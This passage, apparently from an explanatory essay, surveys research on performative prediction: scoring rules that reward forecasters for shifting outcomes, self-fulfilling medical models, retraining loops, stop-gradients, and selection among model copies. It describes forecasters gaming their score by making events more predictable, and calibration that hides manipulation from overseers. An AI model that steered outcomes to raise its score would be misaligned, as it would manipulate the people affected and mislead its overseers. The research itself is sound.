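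The health office with its flu warnings happens to be such an exception. Its response function, *f(p)* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, has its fixed point at exactly 50 per cent, which is also its best report under the quadratic rule. If the risk without any warning were 90 per cent instead of 80, the accurate forecast would be 56.25 per cent, but the best report would be about 54.5 per cent, with a true risk of about 57.3 per cent. The office would gain by understating the danger, because a few more people would then take no precautions and an outbreak would become a little easier to predict. Lowering the forecast raises the risk and still improves the score, so the reward for predictability does not depend on the prophecy being self-fulfilling.

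To assess how common the exceptions are, Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions. They require, roughly, that the draw does not favour any particular value or slope at any point, a condition that standard models of random smooth curves satisfy. With probability one, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is then an optimal report (their Theorem 2). For such a fixed point to be optimal, the random curve would have to cross the diagonal exactly where the curve is level, or at exactly 50 per cent, and each of these has probability zero.

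The theorem rightly leaves out forecasts of 0 and 1. If announcing that a bank will fail makes its failure certain, then *f*(1) = 1, the forecast is perfectly accurate, and no other forecast can score higher under the usual scoring rules. Complete power over the outcome is the only common condition under which an honest forecast also gets the highest score.

Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not solve the problem either. Proposition 1 of the same paper shows that, for any such rule and any fixed point that isn't a certainty, there is a response function with only that fixed point under which some other report scores higher. The construction starts from a world in which the true chance always equals the forecast, so every forecast is a fixed point. Because *G* is strictly convex, some forecast scores higher than the chosen one. The response function is then changed slightly,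 so that the true chance is always a little closer to the chosen point than the forecast was. This leaves the chosen point as the only fixed point, but if the change is small enough, the other forecast still scores higher. For example, suppose the rule is quadratic, the fixed point is 70 per cent, and the true chance moves one per cent of the way from the forecast towards the fixed point. Announcing certainty then makes the true chance 99.7 per cent and scores 0.994, against 0.58 for the accurate forecast.

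The audience in this construction responds weakly enough that changing the forecast always changes the true chance by a smaller amount. Only one forecast can therefore be accurate, but it is not necessarily the best one to give.

### How wrong the best report can be

None of this shows that the errors are large. A forecast that is never exactly honest might always be honest to three decimal places. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore derive a limit. Let *L* be the greatest steepness of the response function, meaning the most by which the true chance can move per point of change in the forecast. For two outcomes, the error in an optimal report is at most

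*L* × |*g(p)*| / *g*′(*p*).

This rearranges the condition for the best report. Under the quadratic rule, the ratio of stake to curvature equals the report's distance from 50 per cent, which is at most 0.5, so the error can't exceed half of *L*. Under the logarithmic rule, the error can't exceed about 0.22 of *L*. In the ballot example *L* is 0.2, so the error can be at most 10 points under the quadratic rule and about 4.5 points under the logarithmic rule. The actual errors are 5.3 and about 4.1 points.

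The same researchers tested whether forecasters would reach the limit by computing optimal reports for linear response functions with slopes between 0 and 1. The worst-case error reached the limit under both rules for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the errors shrank again, because nearly every forecast nearly fulfills itself and a report can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent.

Near that turning point, a small gain in score can favour a large distortion. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the only accurate forecast is 51 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is 100 per cent, which raises the true chance to 75.5 per cent. That report scores 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the accurate forecast. The forecaster gains about 0.01 by making the event much more likely and still exaggerating its chance by more than 24 points.

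A forecast can be close to the true chance it produces and still be very far from the honest fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an audience whose response rises almost one for one with the forecast until it levels off at 80 per cent. The only fully accurate forecast is 80 per cent, which gets a quadratic score of 0.68. If the forecaster instead announces that the event is impossible, its chance falls to 2.4 per cent and the score rises to 0.952. This forecast is off by only 2.4 points, but it has all but prevented an event that the honest forecast would have left likely. When *L* gets close to 1, no strictly proper scoring rule puts a useful limit on a forecast's distance from the fixed point.

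These examples suggest that a good calibration record rules out only the clumsier cases of manipulation, so a person checking a model for manipulation could easily take too much reassurance from it.

### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

With two outcomes, a developer can in theory make the error as small as she likes through her choice of scoring rule. The error depends on the ratio of stake to curvature, so she needs a rule that keeps this ratio small at every report. The exponential function does this because it is proportional to its own slope. If *G(p)* is proportional to *e* raised to the power *Kp*, the ratio is 1/*K* at every report, and the error is at most *L*/*K*, which shrinks as she raises *K*.

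With *K* = 20 in the ballot measure example, the best report is 71.25 per cent and the true chance is 70.25 per cent, so the error falls from 5.3 points to one.

This rule penalizes errors very unevenly. The penalty for a given error is about 28 times as large when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 22,000 times as large at 75 per cent as at 25 per cent. To reduce the error from one point to a tenth of a point, the developer has to set *K* at 200, which makes the penalty roughly 300 trillion times as large at two thirds as at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that no one could sensibly pay a human expert on such a scale, and that a model trained on it may learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. They also prove that any rule that guarantees small errors for a given *L*, exponential or not, must have penalties whose ratio grows exponentially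 as the permitted error shrinks, even within the range from a quarter to three quarters.

A forecaster that reports almost honestly can still have a reason to influence the outcome. Under the exponential rule, honest forecasts score highest when the event is most likely, so a newspaper paid by this rule has even more reason to bring about bank runs. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* in the rule reverses this preference and gives equally accurate forecasts.

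Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose an election has three candidates. Adams starts with a 50 per cent chance, and Brown and Clark always split the rest equally. A forecast that puts Brown ahead of Clark sends some voters to Adams, so that each percentage point of Brown's forecast lead over Clark raises Adams's true chance by a fifth of a point. The accurate forecast is 50, 25 and 25, and it scores 0.375 under the quadratic rule. The forecaster can score higher by reporting a false lead for Brown, because that lead raises Adams's chance. The best report is about 52.3, 29.5 and 18.2, which scores 0.381, although Brown and Clark in fact have about 23.9 per cent each.

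No other scoring rule fixes this, as the shape of *G* shows. *G* forms a bowl over all the possible three-way forecasts, with contour lines like those on a map. Each report corresponds to a flat sheet that touches the bowl at that report, and the forecaster's average score is the height of the sheet above the true probabilities. If the forecaster moves a short way along a contour, the honest score stays the same and the sheet keeps nearly the same tilt, so a sideways error barely lowers the score. If the audience reacts to that move by shifting the true probabilities uphill, the forecaster's average score rises overall. Making the bowl steeper or more sharply curved doesn't remove the contours. The proof works by finding a nearly straight stretch of contour for any given rule and constructing an audience that responds in this way.

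The impossibility result shows only that every rule fails for some audience, and the proof constructs its response function solely to make the rule fail. When influence is slight, the error that the proof guarantees is also slight, at about 0.013 times *L*. The result still matters because a developer who knows only how strongly the audience can react has no rule that is guaranteed to work. Most questions have more than two possible answers, and a language model spreads its probability over every possible next token.

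### How often, and how large

Proofs of this kind show that bad cases exist. To get some idea of typical cases, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, scored by the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions, which determine the true probabilities that result from each forecast. In each function, every forecast that was certain of one outcome led to its own randomly chosen set of true probabilities, and mixed forecasts led to the corresponding mixtures. A program then searched for the best-scoring report for each function. It did not finish within two minutes for 52 functions, which left 948.

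On average, the optimal reports were 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities, so an error of 0.100 could mean that the forecaster overstates one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understates another's by seven. A quarter of the reports were within 0.042 of the true probabilities, and another quarter were off by more than 0.138.

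The size of the error correlated with the strength of the forecaster's influence (about 0.31), but more strongly with the distance of the fixed point from an even split among the five outcomes (0.41). This fits the idea that a forecaster has little stake in which outcome occurs when the honest forecast is close to even. The general limit on errors, which was exact in the worst two-outcome cases, was very loose here, exceeding the actual errors by about 0.40 on average.

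These averages are for random functions, but real audiences don't respond to forecasts at random. A typical published forecast also has much less influence on events than the simulated ones, where every change in the forecast moves all five probabilities. The simulation is good evidence that inaccuracy under performative scoring isn't limited to specially built examples, but we can't infer much from it about how large the inaccuracy would be for an actual forecaster.

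### Paying for honesty with audits

If scores alone can't make honest forecasting the expert's best strategy, a client might also audit the expert. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of forecasts with two possible outcomes. The event has a true probability *p* before the expert announces a forecast, and the announcement changes that probability. The expert receives a score minus the expected penalty for failing an audit, which grows with the distance between the announcement and *p*.

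Chan models two ways an audience can respond to a forecast. In the *drift* model, the true probability moves partway towards the forecast, as when a prediction of inflation leads people to buy before prices rise. In the *reversion* model, a confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win don't vote.

In both models, and for every strictly proper rule, reporting *p* fails to maximise the expert's reward unless *p* is 0, one half or 1. A heavier penalty for a failed audit makes the misreport smaller but never removes it. As the report moves away from *p*, the expected penalty barely rises at first, while the gain grows in proportion to the size of the misreport.

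In the drift model with the quadratic rule, a true probability of 0.7 and a drift of 0.2 give a best report of 0.767 without audits, as for the ballot measure, which is the same problem. If the expected audit penalty equals the score's own deduction for an error of the same size, the best report falls to 0.725. It approaches 0.7 only as the penalty grows without limit.

Which way experts lie depends on how the audience reacts. They exaggerate in the drift model, announcing figures too close to 0 or 1, and hedge towards one half in the reversion model. Chan numerically compared the quadratic and logarithmic rules with the spherical rule, another common strictly proper rule. The logarithmic rule did worst under reversion, and no rule was always best under drift. A client who doesn't know how the public will react therefore can't tell which rule is safest.

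The reversion results need careful interpretation because *p* there is the chance before the forecast, not a fixed point. If the chance starts at 70 per cent and the expert announces 70, the true chance becomes 66.8 per cent, so publishing the forecast that counts as honest makes it inaccurate. An expert who announces a different number may be manipulating the public or just allowing for the effect of publication. Under drift, the honest forecast is also the accurate one, so the finding is easier to interpret.

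Chan does find an arrangement that works: pay the expert a fixed amount and rely entirely on the audit. With no stake in the outcome, the expert has nothing to gain from moving it and reports *p* to avoid the penalty. But the auditor then has to detect departures from the true probability, which is what the client hired the expert to find out. A flat salary also gives the expert no reward for learning more about the question, and Chan concedes that it is unclear what an audit cost would mean for an algorithm. Because the arrangement gives up on scoring accuracy, it mostly replaces the objective rather than repairing it.

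### The forecaster these results assume

All these results concern an ideal maximiser. Oesterheld and colleagues assume an expert who knows the response function, works out the expected score of every possible report, including the report's effect on the outcome, and gives the one with the highest expected score. The results show what a score rewards, but not whether any training process selects for such reports or any trained model seeks them.

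This is a strong assumption. To find that 100 per cent is the best figure to print about the bank, the newspaper's model must predict how readers would react to a headline the paper may never have run. An expert who is wrong about how the audience would react would choose a report based on that mistake, and might score worse than an expert who reports honestly.

Even a system that learns from the effects of its own forecasts may not reach the best possible score. Suppose the newspaper starts at 30 per cent and changes its figure in small steps, keeping each change that raises the average score. From 30, only lowering the figure improves the score, so it falls to about 3 per cent and stays there, with an average score of 0.844. If the newspaper had started at 55 per cent, the same procedure would have raised the figure to 100 per cent, with an average score of 0.892. With the same objective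 and the same audience, the starting figure determines whether the bank is fairly safe or almost certain to fail.

A process that adjusts the prediction while treating outcomes as given does not optimize this score. It can settle only at fixed points, which researchers call performatively stable predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some standard ways of training a model on sampled outcomes work this way, provided that the training converges. They add that a trained model may still optimize a different objective on new questions from the one used in training.

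## Feedback loops between predictions and the world

A forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts simply because people act on it, even if training never rewards influence and the model has no goals. If a developer then uses the results to judge or retrain the model, the effect can last, because those results partly reflect the model's own influence. Some of the clearest examples are in medicine, where doctors often use predicted outcomes to decide who gets treatment.

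### A model deployed once

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It uses its old records to fit a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it could have helped and giving it to patients who gain nothing from it.

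This hypothetical case comes from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, journal version 2025). The following invented figures illustrate what the hospital would find if it checked the model's accuracy. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours, for which the model predicts 60 per cent survival, and half have fast-growing tumours, for which it predicts 40 per cent.

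| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After the model | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The last column measures *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks patients. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. One patient in ten now dies who would have lived, and the model's AUC has gone up because the patients it ranked lower now do even worse.

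Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This definition concerns how well the model ranks patients, not whether a given prediction came true, and it includes models whose use changes nothing. They call a model *harmful* to a group of patients if the group does worse with the model in use than under the old policy.

Their formal setting is simple. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above some threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, so the new policy changes the treatment of just one group. Two results follow:

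- If the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC can't fall. If it lowers that chance in both groups, the AUC must fall.
- The model harms a group exactly when doctors withdraw a treatment that was helping it, or start giving it a treatment that hurts.

Together, these results apply to any hospital where the model predicts survival, doctors used to treat everyone, and the treatment helps both groups. Withholding treatment from the patients with the worse prognosis will then harm them and raise the AUC, regardless of how well the model ranked patients in the old records.

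The same change in AUC can also be a good sign. Suppose doctors start giving a preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug cuts their risk from 30 to 15 per cent, while low-risk patients stay at 10 per cent. If the two groups are the same size, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. It falls because the drug works, which makes the groups' risks more similar. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor performance would be withdrawing one that was helping patients. The table shows how to interpret a change in AUC in each possible case.

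| What the model predicts | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; doctors treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome; doctors treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; doctors treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; doctors treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

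Harmful cases can occur with ordinary drugs and patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated AUCs for a range of ordinary treatment effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They did not look for such models in real hospitals, where policies are rarely as uniform as "treat everyone", so their work shows how the harm can happen but not how often.

### What calibration can reveal

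A model is *calibrated* if 40 per cent of the patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent chance of an outcome have that outcome. Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, although checking it would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example. The model still predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent of them now survive.

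Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if doctors treat everybody as they did before, or change the treatment only where the change has no effect. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration. The heart drug example would fail a calibration check just as the radiotherapy example would, since the model predicts a 30 per cent risk and only 15 per cent of patients have a heart attack. The direction of the error distinguishes the two cases, provided that nothing else changed at the hospital.

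The theorem also implies that a harmful model can look well calibrated after deployment only if it was badly calibrated before. Suppose the first radiotherapy model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 20 per cent chance of survival, when 40 per cent of them survived with treatment. If the hospital then stops treating them and 20 per cent survive, the prediction becomes correct. A hospital that checked calibration only after deployment would not detect the original error.

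American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring such software focuses mostly on predictive performance, which can mislead, as these examples show. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors but not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. This would directly measure how using the model affects patients, regardless of any change in its accuracy.

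### Mistakes that leave no trace

When a forecast is wrong, the outcome usually differs from it, which prompts someone to look for the mistake. A self-fulfilling forecast removes that mismatch. Suppose a clerical error leads a model to list a group of patients as hopeless. If doctors treat them anyway, many recover and the hospital finds the error. If doctors withdraw treatment, the patients die and the hospital records each death as a correct forecast. A series of such forecasts may persuade the doctors to rely on the model more.

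If doctors stop treatment because of a prognosis and the patient dies, nobody finds out whether the prognosis was right, even if the patient would have died with treatment too. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this obstacle to learning as the core problem, ahead of the more familiar worry that predictions change outcomes.

A prediction that was justified when a hospital adopted a model can keep guiding decisions after it has stopped being true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that helps to decide who gets ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the patient's blood outside the body. The hospital excludes anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, which might rule out patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO technology then improves, some of these patients could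 benefit, but the hospital would have no recent cases to show it.

As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. A developer could also look for patients whose doctors made decisions without the model or treated them despite its forecast. Both approaches leave less data to learn from. With the second, a doctor who overrides a bleak prognosis has probably noticed something unusual about the patient, so that patient's recovery may be weak evidence about other patients.

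### Retraining on the results

Hospitals and banks often update their models, but updating a model that has lost its calibration can make matters worse, as it does in the radiotherapy example. A new model fitted to the latest records predicts that 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours will survive, and 20 per cent of those with fast-growing ones. It leads to the same treatment decisions, but because it is calibrated, the hospital loses its only warning that something is wrong.

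Retraining can also settle on different predictions depending on the first model, even if the hospital, patients and treatment are the same. Suppose the hospital treats anyone with a predicted chance of survival above 30 per cent. If the first model correctly predicts 40 per cent for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital treats them, 40 per cent survive, and retraining changes nothing. If the first model is too pessimistic and predicts 25 per cent, the hospital doesn't treat them, 20 per cent survive, and the next model predicts 20 per cent. The hospital still doesn't treat them, so later retraining doesn't change that prediction either.

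Perdomo and colleagues gave loops like this a general mathematical form in 2020. Kehrenberg and colleagues set it out in their survey. A model has parameters *θ*, the numbers that training adjusts. Once a developer deploys it, people respond and new data arrive from a distribution *D(θ)* that depends on the model. Write Risk(*θ*, *D(θ′)*) for the average loss of model *θ* on the data that model *θ′* brings about, where a lower loss means a better score. The framework extends the distinction between stable and optimal predictions to whole models:

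- A *performatively stable* model *θ*ₛ has the lowest Risk(*θ*, *D(θ*ₛ*)*) of any *θ*. Given the data it has brought about, no other model would fit them better.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest Risk(*θ*, *D(θ)*). Here each candidate faces the data that it would itself bring about.

Both of the hospital's self-confirming models are stable, but only the one under which more patients die is optimal. For patients with fast-growing tumours, an accurate forecast of 20 per cent survival scores 0.68 on average under the quadratic rule, while an accurate forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.52.

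Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can test whether a model is stable by collecting the data it produces, fitting a new model to them, and seeing whether it matches the old one. She would have to know how people would respond to every alternative model to show that hers is optimal.

The simplest way to look for a stable model is *repeated retraining*:

1. Fit a model to the existing records and deploy it.
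2. Wait for people to respond, and collect the new outcomes.
3. Fit the model that would do best on those outcomes if they stayed as they are, and deploy that.
4. Repeat until the newly fitted model is the same as the one already in use.

The developer treats each new set of outcomes as a fixed fact about the world, then changes the world by deploying the next model. At each stage, the developer never considers how a different model would have affected the data.

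Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The *sensitivity* *ε* is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point (its strong convexity), and *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a shift in the data moves the fitted model. The theorem requires people's reactions to be weak enough that *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

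For a single probability scored by the quadratic rule, *γ* and *β* are equal, and *ε* is the steepest slope of the response function, so the condition is that the true chance always moves by less than the forecast does. In the ballot measure example, where ten more points in the forecast add two to the true chance, a pollster who starts at 50 per cent moves to 66, then 69.2, then 69.8, approaching the accurate forecast of 70. The health office's warnings make people careful, so its forecasts overshoot. They go from 80 per cent to 32, then to about 61, and approach 50 in ever smaller swings.

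If the response changes abruptly as the prediction changes, the swings may never stop. In the Covid-19 example, where the government prevents any wave it expects, each retraining switches the predicted probability of a wave between 100% and 0%.

Under the same theory, stable and optimal models can be at most 2*L*ε/*γ* apart, where *L* here is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For the ballot measure, this limit is 20 percentage points, and the actual gap between the accurate forecast and the best-scoring one is about 6.7. A developer who finds a stable model has therefore come close to an optimal one if predictions have little influence, but the limit may be too loose to be useful if they have a lot.

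### The bank run, round by round

The newspaper's bank doesn't meet the condition, because readers amplify changes in the forecast when it is near the middle of the range. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence to a single forecast.

Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast, counts how often banks suffer runs, and prints that frequency as the next year's forecast. If one year's forecast is *p*, the next year's is *f(p)*, where *f* is the response function. The table follows two newspapers whose readers react identically.

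| Years of retraining | Newspaper that starts at 50% | Newspaper that starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |
| 12 | 10.3% | 89.1% |

Every starting forecast below 60 per cent leads to 10 per cent, and every one above it leads to 90. A forecast of exactly 60 per cent is also a fixed point, but an unstable one. The newspaper estimates the frequency from a limited number of banks, so chance in a single year's figures could make its estimate a point too high or too low, which is enough to move both the forecast and the actual frequency towards 90 or 10 per cent.

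Neither newspaper is trying to cause or prevent runs, and both report exactly what they observed the year before. An editor looking back over the second newspaper's archive would see that it had slightly underestimated the danger every year and kept correcting itself. To the newspaper's staff, the feedback loop looks like steady learning about a banking system that was more fragile than anyone had thought.

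The score doesn't determine where retraining leads here. A newspaper that starts with a forecast of 55 per cent and retrains ends up at 10 per cent, although small changes that raise the score would take it from 55 up to 100. Its average score even falls during the first few years of retraining, from about 0.503 to 0.499, because the forecast passes through the middle of the range, where runs are hardest to predict.

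### Why ordinary training ignores its own effect

Most modern models learn by gradient training instead of fitting each new set of records from scratch. The software calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them in the direction that reduces it. To see what this calculation leaves out, take the slope of the newspaper's average quadratic score as its forecast rises:

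4(*f(p)* − *p*) + (4*p* − 2)*f′(p)*.

The first term is the benefit of moving the forecast closer to the current true chance. The second is the benefit of changing that chance, which equals the newspaper's stake in a run multiplied by its influence over readers. At 55 per cent, the first term is about −0.05 and the second about +0.25. Raising the forecast would therefore improve the overall score, although lowering it would be better if only the first term counted.

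Ordinary gradient training uses only the first term. The software can calculate how a change in the parameters changes the forecast because it has the model's formula, but it has no formula for how depositors respond. The outcome enters the calculation as a fixed number, 1 if there was a run and 0 if there wasn't, so its slope with respect to the parameters is zero. Programmers can use a *stop-gradient* to make the software treat a quantity as a constant, but it treats outcomes from the outside world this way by default.

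Training of this kind can settle only where the first term is zero, which is where *f(p)* = *p*, and it doesn't compare one such fixed point with another. When the newspaper's model predicts 10 per cent, its prediction matches the rate of runs it observes, so training doesn't change it. The same is true at 90 per cent. Some lopsided scoring rules give one of these predictions a much better score, but that doesn't affect training, because the difference appears only in the term that the software leaves out.

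Kehrenberg and colleagues report convergence to stable models under a wide range of procedures, including when a developer takes a single gradient step per round, updates and redeploys after every new observation, or saves up many updates before redeploying. The proofs mostly assume that the loss has a single lowest point, which is usually not true for large neural networks. For these networks, a weaker guarantee covers only points where training has nearly stopped changing the model.

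A developer can restore the missing term by fitting a second model to how people respond and computing gradients through it. Some of the methods in the survey do this to find the optimal model. Methods that learn by trying different outputs and keeping those that score well can restore the term without modeling how people respond.

### Learning without regret, and markets

In another family of methods, a learner repeatedly makes a forecast, sees the outcome and adjusts. The usual standard for such learners is *regret*, the gap between the learner's total score and the total that the best single forecast would have earned on the same outcomes. A learner has "no regret" if the gap per round shrinks to zero.

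Because regret compares forecasts on the same outcomes, it ignores a forecast's effect on those outcomes, as the stop-gradient does. Suppose the newspaper prints its best-scoring forecast, 100 per cent, every year. On the outcomes that follow, a forecast of 94.6 per cent would have scored about 0.006 more, so the newspaper's yearly regret never disappears. It has no regret if it prints one of the fixed points, 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If a no-regret learner settles on one forecast, that forecast must be a fixed point, but it might be 60 per cent, the worst-scoring of the three. Oesterheld and colleagues also conclude that this standard leads to fixed points and away from the reports that maximise the score.

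Prediction markets behave similarly if every trader is small. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if the bank suffers a run, and depositors take the price as the forecast. At 75 cents the true chance of a run is about 77 per cent, so a trader who understands the situation buys, knowing that her purchase is too small to alarm depositors. Other traders do the same, the price rises, depositors become more nervous, and buying stays profitable until the price reaches 90 cents. Between 10 and 60 cents the contract is worth less than it costs, so traders sell and the price falls towards 10.

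The market therefore reaches a fixed point through traders who each ignore their own effect on it. A trader rich enough to move the price alone can profit from her effect. If she can push the price from 10 cents past 60 before the others sell it back down, their buying will carry it to 90, and the contracts she bought on the way will have gained value.

### How a learner's habits choose between fixed points

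If the score doesn't determine which fixed point the forecasts reach, the outcome depends on things like the starting forecast and how strongly readers react, as in the example of the two newspapers. Any bias in the way the model learns also matters.

Developers often build in such a bias on purpose. A model fitted to few examples tends to make predictions that are too extreme, so developers pull its estimates towards some middle value. This correction can affect whether banks fail, even though it is made for purely statistical reasons. If the newspaper moves every estimate a tenth of the way towards 50 per cent before printing it, the upper fixed point disappears. Wherever the forecast starts, it then settles at about 18 per cent, where the true chance of a run is about 14 per cent. If the newspaper moves its estimates only a twentieth of the way, the upper fixed point survives at about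 83 per cent, and the tipping point rises from 60 to about 63 per cent.

The effect is strongest where people do exactly what the model predicts. Every forecast is then a fixed point, so the data never correct the model and even a tiny bias can build up. If a learner moves its estimates one fiftieth of the way towards 50 per cent in each round, a forecast of 90 per cent falls to about 70 per cent in 34 rounds. *Predictors as Agents* predicts a drift towards simpler forecasts, which would be another example.

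Reactions that slightly exaggerate the forecast also produce drift. Suppose an event's true chance always exceeds the forecast *p* by a tenth of *p*(1 − *p*). A forecast of 50 per cent makes the event 52.5 per cent likely, the retrained model predicts 52.5 per cent, and after about thirty rounds the forecast has passed 95 per cent. By matching the latest records each time, the model has made the world highly predictable, which is the danger described in the Predict-O-Matic story. If reactions had instead made the event less likely than forecast, the same training would have pushed the forecast towards zero.

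A stop-gradient is therefore less reassuring than it might seem. Training that doesn't account for how predictions affect the world won't search for the most damaging self-fulfilling prophecy, but it can still drift into one. Because this training doesn't favor any particular outcome, a developer can't predict the direction of the drift by working out which prediction would score best.

### Learning from people who react

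The iterated bank run assumes that the newspaper sees how all readers respond. Developers usually have to train a model on a sample, such as the customers of a few branches, and then apply it to everybody. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model's accuracy on such a sample indicates its accuracy elsewhere, when people both inside and outside the sample react to its predictions.

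In the worst case Rodemann and colleagues describe, people in the sample make the predictions come true, while the wider population makes them fail. They imagine a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco, who trust it and behave as it predicts, and then releases it across the Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite. Each update on the test drivers makes the model look better but moves it further from what would work for everyone else. They call this an "empirical echo chamber". Unlike an ordinary unrepresentative sample, this one shifts toward the model's predictions while the developer is studying it.

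The paper derives limits on how much worse a model can perform outside its sample than within it. These limits loosen as a larger share of the sample reacts to the predictions, so a developer who uses a model to change people's lives learns less from those people about everybody else. If people's reactions and the retraining amplify each other, the limits also grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

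Rodemann and colleagues applied these limits to German employment records. Job centres give training places to people with a high predicted risk of long unemployment, and the training is meant to make the prediction wrong. In a group of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the recorded details of 1,816, about 3 per cent, changed within two weeks. If these changes are treated as reactions to a model, the limits guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the model's average logarithmic loss in the original population is at most about 0.3 above its loss in training. Nearly all of that margin, 0.29, comes from the 3 per cent who changed. The guarantee is weak, because always predicting 50 per cent gives a loss of only 0.69. The records contain no real predictions, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration.

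They advise against constantly updating the model. The first model, fitted before anyone had reacted to its predictions, has the best worst-case guarantee, and later data are more useful for estimating how strongly people respond than for retraining. A retrained model may still do better when people's reactions are mild or similar everywhere.

Direct evidence on how real feedback loops develop is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues found no data set that records how a population responded to a range of deployed models. Most experiments combine a fixed set of real records with an invented rule for how people react, so they test algorithms against assumptions about behaviour. Real reactions can take years to appear, as when a bank introduces a new lending model and waits to see its effect on defaults, and retraining may need many rounds. Trying out models on people to map their responses may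 also be unethical.

Even a long record may not help if one model made all the forecasts in it, because the record doesn't show what would have happened after different forecasts. A newspaper that has put the chance of a bank run at 90 per cent for ten years has excellent evidence that runs follow that forecast nine times out of ten, but no evidence about what depositors would do if it printed 10 per cent.

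## Training methods that reward influence over outcomes

Ordinary gradient training leaves out a forecast's effect on its outcome, because the software treats the outcome as a constant. Premise 4 of the accuracy argument, that optimisation uses whatever routes to a higher score are within its reach, therefore fails for the most common way of training a model. It may still hold for others. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if nobody computes a gradient through that influence:

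- The model searches over possible predictions and picks one by its expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as competition between firms.
- A model trained only on past data generalises to a setting where its predictions have effects.
- Developers build a powerful model by a process that doesn't rely on gradient updates.

Selection among models has the most direct experimental evidence. Most of today's language-model forecasters are cases of generalisation from past data.

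### Searching by expected score

*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the chance is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. As in the Covid-19 example, no forecast for these patients can be accurate. If the hospital kept retraining its model, the forecasts would swing back and forth across the threshold.

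A program that searches for the best-scoring forecast would settle on exactly 70 per cent, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care. Without that care, nine in ten patients die, and the forecast averages 0.74 under the quadratic rule. With any higher forecast, the extra care saves most of the patients, but the forecast scores at most 0.18.

The program picks 70 per cent only if it recalculates the chance of death for each candidate forecast. A developer could build this in by accident, for instance by having one model draft ten forecasts and another simulate what would happen after the hospital received each one.

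### Selection between copies of a model

Selection can reward influence even if no part of the system simulates anything, as with the newspaper chain. Suppose a news site uses two copies of a model to predict whether readers will click on a story, each for a separate group of readers. Half the readers in each group are regulars, who click 90 per cent of the time, and the other half click 50 per cent of the time. The first copy predicts both rates correctly and averages 0.66 under the quadratic rule.

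Through an accident of training, the second copy forecasts 60 per cent for the less predictable readers. The site therefore shows them more sensational stories, and many of them stop visiting. In the first month, the second copy's error lowers its average score to 0.65. By the second month, regulars make up 80 per cent of its audience and its average score is 0.75. Its two-month average is 0.70, so an outer loop that keeps the copy with the better average deletes the accurate one.

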